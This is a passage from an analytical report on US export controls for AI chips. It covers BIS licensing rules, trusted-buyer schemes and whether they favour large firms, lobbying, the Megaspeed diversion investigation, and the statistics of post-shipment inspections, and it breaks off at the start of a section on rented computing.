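The checks on the buyer rely on the exporter, which must certify that the sale involves no banned user or use, and that the buyer screens its customers and has security measures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter must also give BIS a list of the remote users who are in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, that list could include nearly all of its customers. Mortlock and colleagues warn that some of the information BIS wants may be hard to obtain.

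They also read the use of outside laboratories as a sign that BIS was no longer satisfied with companies certifying themselves. If so, BIS fixed only the easier part of the problem, because a lab can measure a chip's speed in an afternoon and the manufacturer has little chance of hiding it. It is much harder to establish whether a data centre in Shanghai turns away military customers, and for that BIS still depends on an exporter that wants the sale and a buyer that wants the chips.

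Other conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay US orders or take up factory capacity needed for them, and the volume of those sales may not exceed a set share of US sales. Warren welcomed these terms and argued that BIS would not approve any H200 licences if it applied them in good faith, because American demand for AI chips far exceeded supply. But BIS did not say what data an exporter would need to prove that supply was sufficient, so officials had wide discretion to decide otherwise.

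President Trump also announced a 25 percent tariff on these chips when a company imports them into the United States and then re-exports them. Mortlock and colleagues see the two measures as a single strategy to let American chipmakers sell more abroad while prioritizing computing capacity at home.

A Chinese buyer that meets all these requirements gets deliveries under one licence but no standing approval, so BIS can ask the same questions again before the next sale.

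### A licence for five countries, with an exemption

From May 2025, most buyers in South-East Asia and Brazil could receive advanced chips without a US licence if they had no Chinese parent company and did not intend a prohibited use. The November 2026 rule ended this for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS said presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

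The licence requirement does not apply to chips destined for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, that company can be the ultimate consignee or the end-user, and the party that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report to BIS. If a Malaysian company and the local subsidiary of an American company each build a data centre in Malaysia, the Malaysian company's supplier must apply for a licence, while the subsidiary's supplier can ship the same chips and file a report.

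There is a reasonable argument for treating them differently, because US authorities can fine an American parent company or prosecute its managers. The German arms cases showed how much depends on whether the exporting state can punish people who break a promise. But regulators learn little from a California headquarters about how secure a data centre in Johor is or who rents its machines. US authorities asked Data Center VEU applicants about both. A separate part of the November rule, on remote access, partly fills this gap by requiring a licence when a data centre in any country supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

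The exemption also favours the large American cloud companies over their local competitors, whatever BIS intended.

BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives both security and trade reasons for the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) It says the administration wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate business, but doesn't want anyone to use data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The press release also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to describe its own regulation.

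The rule took effect the day BIS published it, with a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way. Companies and governments have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators, chip designers and manufacturers to consider raising their concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations.

The rule also puts pressure on host governments. In 2024 BIS wanted assurances from them before it approved a data centre. It now says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements, a lower standing in the US export control system, or Entity List designations for the foreign companies involved. These penalties are more flexible than a ban on all exports, so the United States may be more willing to use them. But a government that has promised nothing may see little reason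 to help, especially when the new licence requirement applies to its own companies but not to their American rivals.

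## Why large companies gain most from trusted status

The UAE list names eight American technology companies, all of them very large. Large buyers gain most from a scheme that saves trouble on each shipment because they receive the most shipments, but that doesn't explain why so few small buyers get trusted status.

Critics often attribute large companies' advantage to capture, meaning that a scheme's design, costs or enforcement come to favour the firms it regulates. The term covers three very different situations. Officials short of time may prefer to vet buyers who order a lot, the cost of qualifying may deter small firms, or companies may have influenced the rules or the people who enforce them. Companies have sought an advantage only in the third, and each situation has a different remedy.

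| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials pick high-volume buyers to save work | Approvals go to the buyers who use the most licences | Officials pass over frequent buyers for rare ones |
| Fixed costs shut small firms out | Small firms with good records don't apply, and more do when the cost falls | Small firms apply and officials refuse them |
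| Firms influence the rules or their enforcement | A rule or a case changes in a firm's favour after it contacts officials, with no other good reason | Firms with the same access lose, or the change helps their rivals |

### Saving work for licensing officers

The first explanation comes from BIS, which said that fewer routine reviews would let officials "better focus their resources" on more worrying exports, according to FreightWaves' *Commerce approves first 5 Chinese firms for VEU status*. The five companies had accounted for 150 licences between 2002 and 2006. In 2006 they made up 18 percent of licensed US exports to China, worth about $54.3 million, and Commerce hoped that five more approvals would raise the share to 40 percent.

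The 150 licences average 30 a year, or six per company. In exchange for not having to process them, officials had to vet each company at length and keep reviewing it afterwards. A buyer that needed one licence a year would probably have made more work for officials as a validated end-user than as an ordinary customer, which alone could explain why small buyers were missing.

That 18 percent of the value represented a smaller share of the licensing work. GAO's figures work out at about 244 China licences a year for chip-making equipment and materials alone. The five companies received 30 licences a year, and even if all of them had been for such goods, they would have made up only 12 percent of that category.

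The 40 percent target also suggests that officials didn't simply choose the biggest buyers first. Commerce expected the second five to add 22 percentage points, compared with 18 for the first five. If officials had chosen by size alone, the second five should have added less. Officials' familiarity with the first five may have mattered more than the buyers' size, although the target may also have assumed that trade would grow.

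Officials also had a commercial motive. According to a 2007 note by the law firm Barnes Richardson, *BIS Announces Approval of Five Chinese Companies for VEU Program*, the program would help American exporters compete, particularly where foreign rivals already sold similar goods. A department that wants more exports will favour big customers even if no company asks it to.

BIS has more reason to reduce its workload now than it did in 2007. *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* (Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg) reports that the agency has lost about a fifth of its licensing staff and that chipmakers wait months for approval. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, insists on personally examining nearly every application. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (Transport Topics) adds that BIS has taken on a growing number of other tasks,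 including a series of industry investigations.

Slow licensing makes an exemption more valuable to the companies that have one and hurts everyone who still needs a license. If workload is the main cause of the delays, the government should hire more licensing officers. This would help small buyers without weakening any check.

### The cost of qualifying

Suppose a data-centre operator spends $5 million a year on qualifying for trusted status and keeping it. The money goes on security staff, auditors, lawyers and customer screening. The figure is only an illustration, but the arithmetic holds for any fixed cost:

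Cost per chip = annual compliance cost ÷ chips bought that year

- A buyer of 1,000 chips pays $5,000 a chip.
- A buyer of 100,000 chips pays $50 a chip.

If a chip costs $30,000, compliance adds about 17 percent to the price for the small buyer and less than 0.2 percent for the large one. A small buyer that orders only once, but has to keep up its compliance program for the five years it runs the chips, will spend $25,000 per chip on compliance, almost as much as the chip cost.

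Trusted status is worth having only if it saves a company more than it costs. If it saves $500 a chip in delays and legal fees, the company must buy 10,000 chips a year to break even. A sensible company that buys fewer would stay with ordinary licences and not apply, even if its record were spotless.

Some of the cost grows with size, since a bigger operator has more buildings to guard and more customers to screen. If only $1 million were fixed and the rest came to $40 a chip, the small buyer would pay $1,040 a chip and the large one still $50. The gap would shrink from a hundredfold to about twentyfold. The Data Center VEU probably had a large fixed cost, because an operator had to write an information security plan and document its network whether it owned 1,000 chips or 100,000.

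Two defence trade schemes provide a test of this. Under a 2009 EU directive, a member state can certify an arms company as a reliable recipient, and suppliers elsewhere in the EU can then send it certain goods under a general licence. The company must show experience in defence work, make a senior executive personally responsible for transfers, and describe its compliance program. Since 2024, the United States has also waived the licence requirement for many arms transfers to authorised users in Britain and Australia.

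Relatively few companies have sought the EU certificate. Qualifying may cost too much, or the certificate may not be worth much because member states' general licences differ in what they cover. We can't tell which from the total number of certified companies. It would be more useful to compare the size of the companies that became certified with the size of those that could have.

The arrangement between the United States, Britain and Australia allows a better comparison. American companies mainly need to be registered with the State Department and in good standing, while British and Australian companies have to apply to enrol and be accepted. If fixed costs keep small firms out, small firms should make up a larger share of participants in the United States, where joining is cheaper, than in Britain and Australia. If the shares are similar, the cost of enrolling probably isn't the main obstacle.

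### What the lobbying records show

American companies have to disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they raise. NVIDIA's filing for the first quarter of 2025, quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months To Lobby*, lists a BIS interim final rule numbered 00636. This is apparently the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government decided in May 2025 not to enforce.

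The timing fits the idea that NVIDIA's lobbying worked, but the European Commission had objected too, and new administrations often drop their predecessors' rules. The outcome also doesn't fit well with the theory that large buyers owe their advantage to lobbying. The big American cloud companies were the most likely to qualify for the rule's universal trusted status, but NVIDIA, itself a very large company, lobbied against the rule. It sells to buyers of every size and had no reason to want most of them held back. Without the rule, small buyers in most countries needed neither a licence nor trusted status.

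NVIDIA was not the biggest spender either. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives these totals for 2025, covering every subject the companies raised:

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million |
| Amazon | $17.89 million |
| Alphabet | $13.10 million |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million |
| NVIDIA | $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 total |

The companies also do not all want the same thing. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* reports that the AI developer Anthropic, whose chief executive supports restricting chip exports to China, spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than NVIDIA did.

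Lobbying filings are a poor guide to what the money achieved. Quiver Quantitative, a data service, summarises an NVIDIA filing for the last quarter of 2025 that reports $1.46 million of spending and lists the Chip Security Act and an amendment to the annual defence bill as subjects. Such filings don't record what the company asked for. Politicians' estimates also need care. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks said NVIDIA had spent $5 million against his bill to restrict chip sales to China, according to JC Post's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). That is slightly more than the company reported for all its federal lobbying in 2025.

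### The "trusted United States persons" clause

Banks, Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer were among the senators behind the GAIN AI Act. The bill (U.S. Congress, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025) would require anyone seeking to export advanced AI chips to a country of concern to certify that American customers have priority. According to BillTrack50's summary, the seller would have to give those customers at least 15 business days to ask about the chips, have no backlog of American orders, and offer foreign buyers no better terms.

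The sponsors presented the policy as help for small buyers. A version in the Congressional Record (2025) lists small businesses, startups and universities among those it should benefit. Warren said such customers should not have to wait behind Chinese technology giants.

The bill also contained an exemption for "trusted United States persons". According to ExecutiveGov, they could export chips to certain non-adversary countries if the shipments stayed under US control and met conditions on security and ownership. Digital Policy Alert describes a similar exemption in the House version of October 2025.

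This exemption helps American companies that build data centres abroad and keep control of them, and the large cloud providers are best placed to do that. It does nothing for a university or a startup that wants chips for its own laboratory. The bill was meant to protect small customers at home, but the exemption would have made it easier for large companies to expand overseas.

This makes the clause look like the work of lobbyists, but Congress might also want stricter rules for China without slowing American data centres in friendly countries, which would require some such exemption. Earlier drafts would help show which explanation is right, especially if the wording changed after a company proposed the change. A minimum company size in the clause would also point to lobbying, because it would be much harder to justify on security grounds.

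The clause did not become law with that year's defence bill because the final version left out the act. The Senate had included the act in its version in October 2025, but the House had not, according to a Brookings analysis which argues that the act would undermine the American lead in AI.

On paper, the November 2026 exemption depends on whether a company has its headquarters in America, not on its size. A small American company gets it on the same terms as Microsoft and has almost no fixed cost because it needs no application, but few small American companies build data centres in Malaysia. The UAE list is stronger evidence of a preference for large companies, because BIS named individual companies and a small American firm would have to ask to join.

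### Reported limits on contact with NVIDIA

A company can also benefit from weak enforcement. In November 2026, Bloomberg and The New York Times reported on a Commerce Department investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought NVIDIA chips. Officials suspected that some of the chips had gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The official account comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, reported in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. The next month NVIDIA put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents visited the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

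Bloomberg reported that NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Kessler about the matter in late summer 2025. According to the summary in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026), BIS staff had to send all their requests to NVIDIA through Kessler after the call.

The New York Times reported that Teter also emailed the agents in August 2025, saying Kessler had given NVIDIA permission to contact them. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, the agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following the rules strictly in handling the case. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case.

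NVIDIA says Teter contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book" and at a record level. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports both responses and notes that the order of events does not prove the call led to the restriction. Commerce has not identified who gave the instruction or said whether it affected the case. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of the account rests on unnamed officials and recorded no charges as of 1 December.

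The allegations have since widened. On 3 December, CBS News reported that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of NVIDIA chips to China had almost stopped in 2025. Investigators blamed interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, and said they had begun taking cases to the FBI, according to the CBS report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). A former official said that "cases died inside Commerce". Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate and that Democrats in Congress are examining whether NVIDIA's contacts influenced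 the Megaspeed case.

Even if every reported event took place, there could be explanations other than influence. Kessler was already reviewing nearly every licence application himself, and he may have centralised contact with NVIDIA for the same reason. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging", which could stall cases even if no company intervened.

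Congress could test these explanations with records that Commerce should have. The most useful would be the written instruction, with its date and author. Congress should also ask whether agents investigating other chipmakers' products had to go through Kessler. If they did, the instruction looks like his management style. If the restriction applied only to the NVIDIA cases and began just after the call, the evidence of influence would be much stronger. The date of the handover matters too, because the restriction could have done little harm if the Justice Department was already running the case when it began.

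### The argument for preferring large firms

Defenders of the current pattern have a good reply, which is that large companies are easier to inspect and have more to lose.

An inspector can count 100,000 chips in ten visits if the chips sit in ten large data centres, but needs 100 visits if 100 small operators hold them. This difference is important because US officers in China averaged only 55 end-use checks a year. A large operator is also more likely to employ compliance staff and keep the records an inspector needs.

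The point about losses can be put as a simple condition. A company that thinks only about money will keep its promise if:

chance of getting caught × loss if caught > gain from diversion

If a diversion would earn $50 million, a large company that would lose $2 billion in future business if caught should be deterred by any chance of detection above 2.5 percent. For a small company with $60 million to lose, the expected chance would have to exceed 83 percent. A shell company set up for a single deal has almost nothing to lose, so inspections may not deter it at all.

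This is a serious argument for caution about small and unknown buyers, but it overlooks that an employee may gain from a deal that would ruin the employer. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Supermicro. They accuse Liaw of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in South-East Asia (Fortune, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. If the allegations are true, a large company with much to lose did not stop one of its directors from diverting its servers.

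In a letter to Lutnick that month, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Banks and Warren argued that if NVIDIA could not detect the alleged diversion of chips bound for South-East Asia, it was unlikely to police customers in China. They wanted BIS to stop relying on assurances from executives with "a financial stake in the outcome", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026).

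A large company has more to lose only if the government is willing to revoke its trusted status. BIS ended the status of Samsung's Chinese plants, so size does not guarantee protection. But a government will hesitate to cut off a company whose investment or technology it needs, and the company knows this. In the condition above, that hesitation lowers the expected loss and can cancel much of the advantage of size.

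Finally, a company that places large orders is not necessarily large or established. According to trade records cited by YAC News, Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing NVIDIA technology between June 2024 and February 2026. An agency that chose buyers by volume to save itself work would have put Megaspeed near the top of its list.

The reply therefore supports choosing buyers with a long history, a fixed location and other business at stake. Many large companies fit that description, but so does a university that has been on the same campus for a century and wants 1,000 chips for one machine room, where an inspector could count them in a day.

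## What inspections after delivery can detect

An inspector who counts the chips in a machine room learns whether they are there that day. The exporting state also wants to know whether they will stay there, and whether other buyers' chips are where they should be. How much one visit helps answer those questions depends on how officials chose the site, how much warning the owner had, and what officials did with the inspector's report.

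### From selection to rating

BIS makes some end-use checks before the goods leave, to establish that the buyer is genuine. Most are post-shipment verifications, which take place after delivery. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports to Russia and Belarus, describes the process in five steps:

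1. Targeting: a specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, and submits a proposed check for approval.
2. Scheduling: the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit with the US embassy.
3. Inspection: the officer visits the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
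4. Documentation: within five days, the specialist records the result and recommends a rating, which a supervisor approves or changes.
5. Follow-up: after a bad result, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list, so that its later licence applications get a closer look, and may open an investigation.

Before the visit, the specialist tries to get the licence, the shipping documents and a description of the goods from the exporter. Without these, the officer may not know exactly what to look for, but BIS does not require them.

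A "favourable" rating means the buyer is complying fully. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or the officer could not find it.

### The main programs

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of all the checks. The bureau as a whole had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, but GAO found that it had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put funding for the bureau's defence-related work, which includes end-use checks, at $239 million,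 about twice the 2024 figure.

Inspectors check only a small share of exports. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), China and Hong Kong received about 1.79 million US exports in fiscal year 2024, and BIS selected 174 of them for verification, or about one in 10,300. The yearly number ranged from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023. The export total appears to include goods that aren't subject to export controls, so BIS probably checks a larger share of sensitive goods.

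The State Department runs a separate program, Blue Lantern, for the arms exports it licenses. According to a summary of the program's latest annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department started checks on more than 390 licences and applications in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before. It closed more than 350 cases and rated 27 percent of them unfavourable, down from more than a third in 2024.

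The Pentagon's Golden Sentry program monitors weapons that the US government itself transfers to other governments. Its hardest test has been Ukraine, where the United States sent large quantities of weapons into an active war. The Intercept (2025) reports that the Pentagon's watchdog at first found shortfalls in tracking sensitive items. Later reviews found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its monitoring. Ukraine also had strong reasons to cooperate, which many recipients lack.

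The Pentagon has been better at noticing possible violations than the State Department has been at ruling on them. In February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 incidents that might have broken US arms agreements, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). The State Department must decide which incidents to report to Congress, and it had reported three since 2019. It could not show GAO that it had considered whether most of the known incidents met the legal test for reporting. Pentagon staff abroad told GAO that they used "professional judgment" to decide which incidents to pass on, so the Pentagon's list may be incomplete.

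Like Switzerland, Germany has on-site inspections, in its case for small arms. Both countries write the right to inspect into the buyer's end-use promise, so a buyer that turns inspectors away breaks that promise, whatever it did with the weapons.

### Why the unfavourable share is not a diversion rate

The State Department chooses many Blue Lantern cases because something looks suspicious, so the program's 27 percent figure does not show how often American arms exports are diverted. The department keeps a watch list of about 295,000 names and uses matches to pick candidates for a check. Some checks also take place before shipment, before anything could have been diverted.

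The reasons for the unfavourable ratings matter more than the total:

| Reason | Cases in fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 55 |
| Damaging information about the foreign party, or doubts about its reliability | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or the delivery | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed | 9 |
| No secure storage | 5 |

None of these reasons proves diversion. The most common is refusal, which may hide a diversion or may only mean that a company dislikes having American officials on its premises. The reasons add up to more than 27 percent of the closed cases, so some cases must have had more than one.

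Regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable share for South and Central Asia rose from 17 to 50 percent in a year. But the region accounted for only 4 percent of the checks started, or about 16, so a handful of cases could have caused the whole change.

Comparing programs is also tricky because BIS counts refusals separately. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, its officers made 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus and rated 38 unfavourable (6 percent) and 94 unverified (14 percent). Counting the unverified cases as unfavourable, as Blue Lantern's method would, raises the BIS rate from 6 percent to 20 percent, much closer to Blue Lantern's 27 percent.

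Assuming every favourable and unfavourable rating was correct, the true violation rate among those 676 shipments was between 6 percent, if nothing was wrong in the unverified cases, and 20 percent, if something was wrong in all of them. That rate is weak evidence of the rate among the millions of exports that BIS did not select.

### How many items to check

An exporting state that wants a rate has to choose at random. Suppose that a fraction *d* of a buyer's chips is missing, and an inspector looks for *n* of them, picked at random from the delivery records. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *d* of being a chip that is still there. The probability that all *n* are still there is (1 − *d*)ⁿ, so:

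Chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

To have a 95 percent chance, the inspector needs ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *d*) checks, rounded up:

| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the share missing.

The size of the site makes little difference to the number of checks needed, provided the same share of chips is missing. An inspector needs 299 checks if 1,000 chips are missing from a data centre that should have 100,000, and 258 if 10 are missing from a site that should have 1,000. Large sites are therefore more efficient to inspect, since roughly the same day's work covers a hundred times as many chips.

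An inspector who finds all 299 chips can be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of the stock is gone, but at the large site that could still mean several hundred diverted chips.

The formula also helps explain why a national program can find diversion regularly and still deter few people. Suppose that 1 percent of exports to China and Hong Kong were diverted, and that BIS had picked its 174 verifications for 2024 at random. It would have had an 83 percent chance of finding at least one diverted shipment, but it could have expected to find fewer than two of the roughly 17,900 diverted shipments.

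A company that received 100 shipments that year would have had about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them would be checked. In the earlier example, the chance of getting caught had to exceed 2.5 percent to deter a large company with $2 billion to lose. BIS improves its odds of catching violators by concentrating its checks on suspicious buyers, so a company with a spotless reputation is the least likely to be checked.

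### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula assumes that inspectors choose items at random, the owner has no time to prepare, inspectors can tell one item from another, and the stock stays where it is. All four assumptions are doubtful in practice.

Because an officer can make only a few visits, BIS has good reason to choose those where trouble is likely rather than choose at random. But the auditors found that its specialists did not follow a consistent method for judging risk. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Most of those interviewed did not know or did not use the main document that defines a high-risk shipment. The specialists searched millions of records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

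BIS could keep most of its checks for suspicious cases and still estimate how common violations are overall. If it set aside 300 of its roughly 1,800 yearly verifications for randomly chosen shipments of controlled goods, it would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation if the true rate were 1 percent. It would also learn whether its specialists' choices turn up more violations than random selection. In exchange, it would make 300 fewer visits to buyers it already suspects.

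The same problem arises inside the building. If the owner chooses which racks the inspector sees, the formula does not apply.

It is hard for American officers to inspect a company without warning, because they need its consent and often its government's, as Commerce discovered when it tried to review validated end-users in China in 2008. A company can use the notice to find its records or, if it is dishonest, to hide violations. BIS can at least record how long each visit took to arrange and treat an unexplained delay as a reason to inspect again.

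Telling items apart is a matter of serial numbers, and of making sure that the number belongs to a working machine. Suppose that an inspector recognises only a fraction *s* of the gaps, because something that looks right is standing in the empty place. The formula becomes:

Chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *d* × *s*)ⁿ

With 1 percent missing and half of the gaps disguised, the inspector needs 598 checks instead of 299. If the disguise always works, *s* is zero and no number of checks will help. The inspector then needs a better test, such as switching the machine on.

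In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors and fabricated documents (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Finally, a company could move chips between its sites, so an officer who visits two of them a week apart might count the same chips twice. Inspecting both sites on the same day would prevent this but requires more officers. Between visits, inspectors cannot tell where the chips are unless the chips can report their own location.

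### Checks that nobody made or followed up

Some failures happen after BIS has chosen a case. The Inspector General's audit of China and Hong Kong covered 642 verifications that BIS had selected between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, and found 99 still open. Nobody had carried out the check for 23 of them. The goods involved were worth $1.75 million. The published count of verifications therefore slightly overstates the number of visits.

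Specialists had failed to close the other 76 on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had not put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on its watch list. A company could fail a check and then apply for its next licence without the extra scrutiny that was supposed to follow. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the bureau's case system cannot send reminders. BIS accepted both the auditors' recommendations and dealt with the 13 cases.

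The audit of Russian and Belarusian controls found similar gaps, including in the evidence behind the ratings. In 111 of the 157 cases that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed, the system of record lacked shipping documents or evidence from the visit. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not find even the officer's trip report. Supervisors had to approve ratings without seeing everything the officer had collected.

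BIS also did little about buyers it could not check. It can put them on its public Unverified List, which warns exporters and brings extra restrictions, but it did so after only 8 of the 94 checks that ended with an unverified result. In one case, a company had not answered the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposed to be. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it for the list. BIS supervisors blamed staff turnover.

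Refusals are a worse problem than the small number of visits. A buyer that has diverted its goods can let the inspector in and risk an unfavourable rating, or refuse and become unverified. If refusing usually has no consequences, it is the obvious choice, and adding inspectors will mostly lead to more refusals. Listing every company that refuses without a good reason would take some paperwork but no extra travel.

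### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company at the centre of the dispute over NVIDIA's contacts with Commerce, is one of the few AI chip buyers known to have received an end-use check. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the case in a joint statement on 16 November:

- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity.
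- In May 2025 its investigators asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site check and interviewed the chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments did not disclose how many chips the agents looked for, how many they found or what rating they gave. But officials suspected Megaspeed before they visited it, so the check did not uncover the case, though it may have produced evidence for it.

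The visit can hardly have been a surprise, since Singapore's police and customs had been investigating Megaspeed and other companies since February 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The investigators suspected false declarations about servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else. A count in Singapore could not have answered that without a matching count in Malaysia.

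Interviews have limits too. In February 2026, the Singaporean police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, who had left in August 2025, had committed an offence. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and they issued a warning and barred her from returning (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*).

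Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it has cooperated with the US authorities, and has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. BIS could test that inventory by choosing 299 serial numbers at random and asking to see those machines. It would have to choose them from the suppliers' sales records, because a sample taken from Megaspeed's own inventory could not include a chip that Megaspeed had left off.

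On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the site check, BIS filed a rule putting Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state that any had taken place. NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the trade records of Megaspeed's purchases run to February 2026, which suggests that equipment kept arriving through other sellers, which were not bound by NVIDIA's decision.

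Prosecutors had announced no charges over the chips by early December. They are separately examining whether the former chief executive acted as an unregistered foreign agent, but have not charged her with any crime (Faisal, 2026, *DOJ Probes Ex-Megaspeed Executive Alice Huang*). The Attorney General said prosecutors had no evidence on which to charge anyone at NVIDIA.

### Smuggling prosecutions and the number of diverted chips

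According to the joint statement, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since the Trump administration took office in January 2025, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The Supermicro case is the largest, at $2.5 billion. In a newer case, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses a technology company's owner of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers to China. Singapore has also charged several people over server purchases.

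These cases allow a rough estimate of the chips involved. The two American ones come to $2.8 billion. If each accelerator costs $40,000 with its share of the server, which is an assumption, that would buy:

$2,800,000,000 ÷ $40,000 = 70,000 chips

An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" reaching Chinese customers in the Supermicro case, which suggests a much lower number. Even 900 servers with eight chips each would hold only 7,200 chips. The two estimates differ roughly tenfold, even though investigators have studied the case closely. The $2.5 billion may cover everything the defendants allegedly planned or sold, while the official may have meant only the servers that investigators had traced.

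Total diversion also can't be measured from the prosecutions, because they leave out undetected cases and some of the allegations may fail in court. A rise in cases could mean more smuggling or more effort to catch it. Indictments in all BIS export cases rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, when the bureau was stepping up enforcement.

A sounder method would be for officials to take the number of chips sold to buyers in a country and subtract those they can locate in working data centres there. The remainder would be an upper limit on the number of sold chips that had left the country, since some would be in warehouses, in transit or at sites that officials had missed. For Singapore and Malaysia, BIS could begin with the sales records it requested from NVIDIA in May 2025, but it would also need the server makers' records, because many buyers never deal with NVIDIA directly.

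## When the chips stay in place but the user changes

Officials who locate a chip in a working data centre still don't know who is using it. The owner can rent out its computing power over the internet, so a company that could not have bought the chip can train a model on it from another continent. Checking serial numbers on site would not reveal this, because the chips would all still be there.

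End-use promises are mostly written for items that people must physically have in order to use. A police force that wants embargoed rifles has to take delivery of them, and that delivery breaks the clause against retransfer. But a data centre operator can change who uses the chips in minutes without moving them, and several customers can use one server at once. A customer that has finished training a model can download and keep it, so cutting off the customer's access afterwards doesn't take the model away.

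### How rented computing escaped export control

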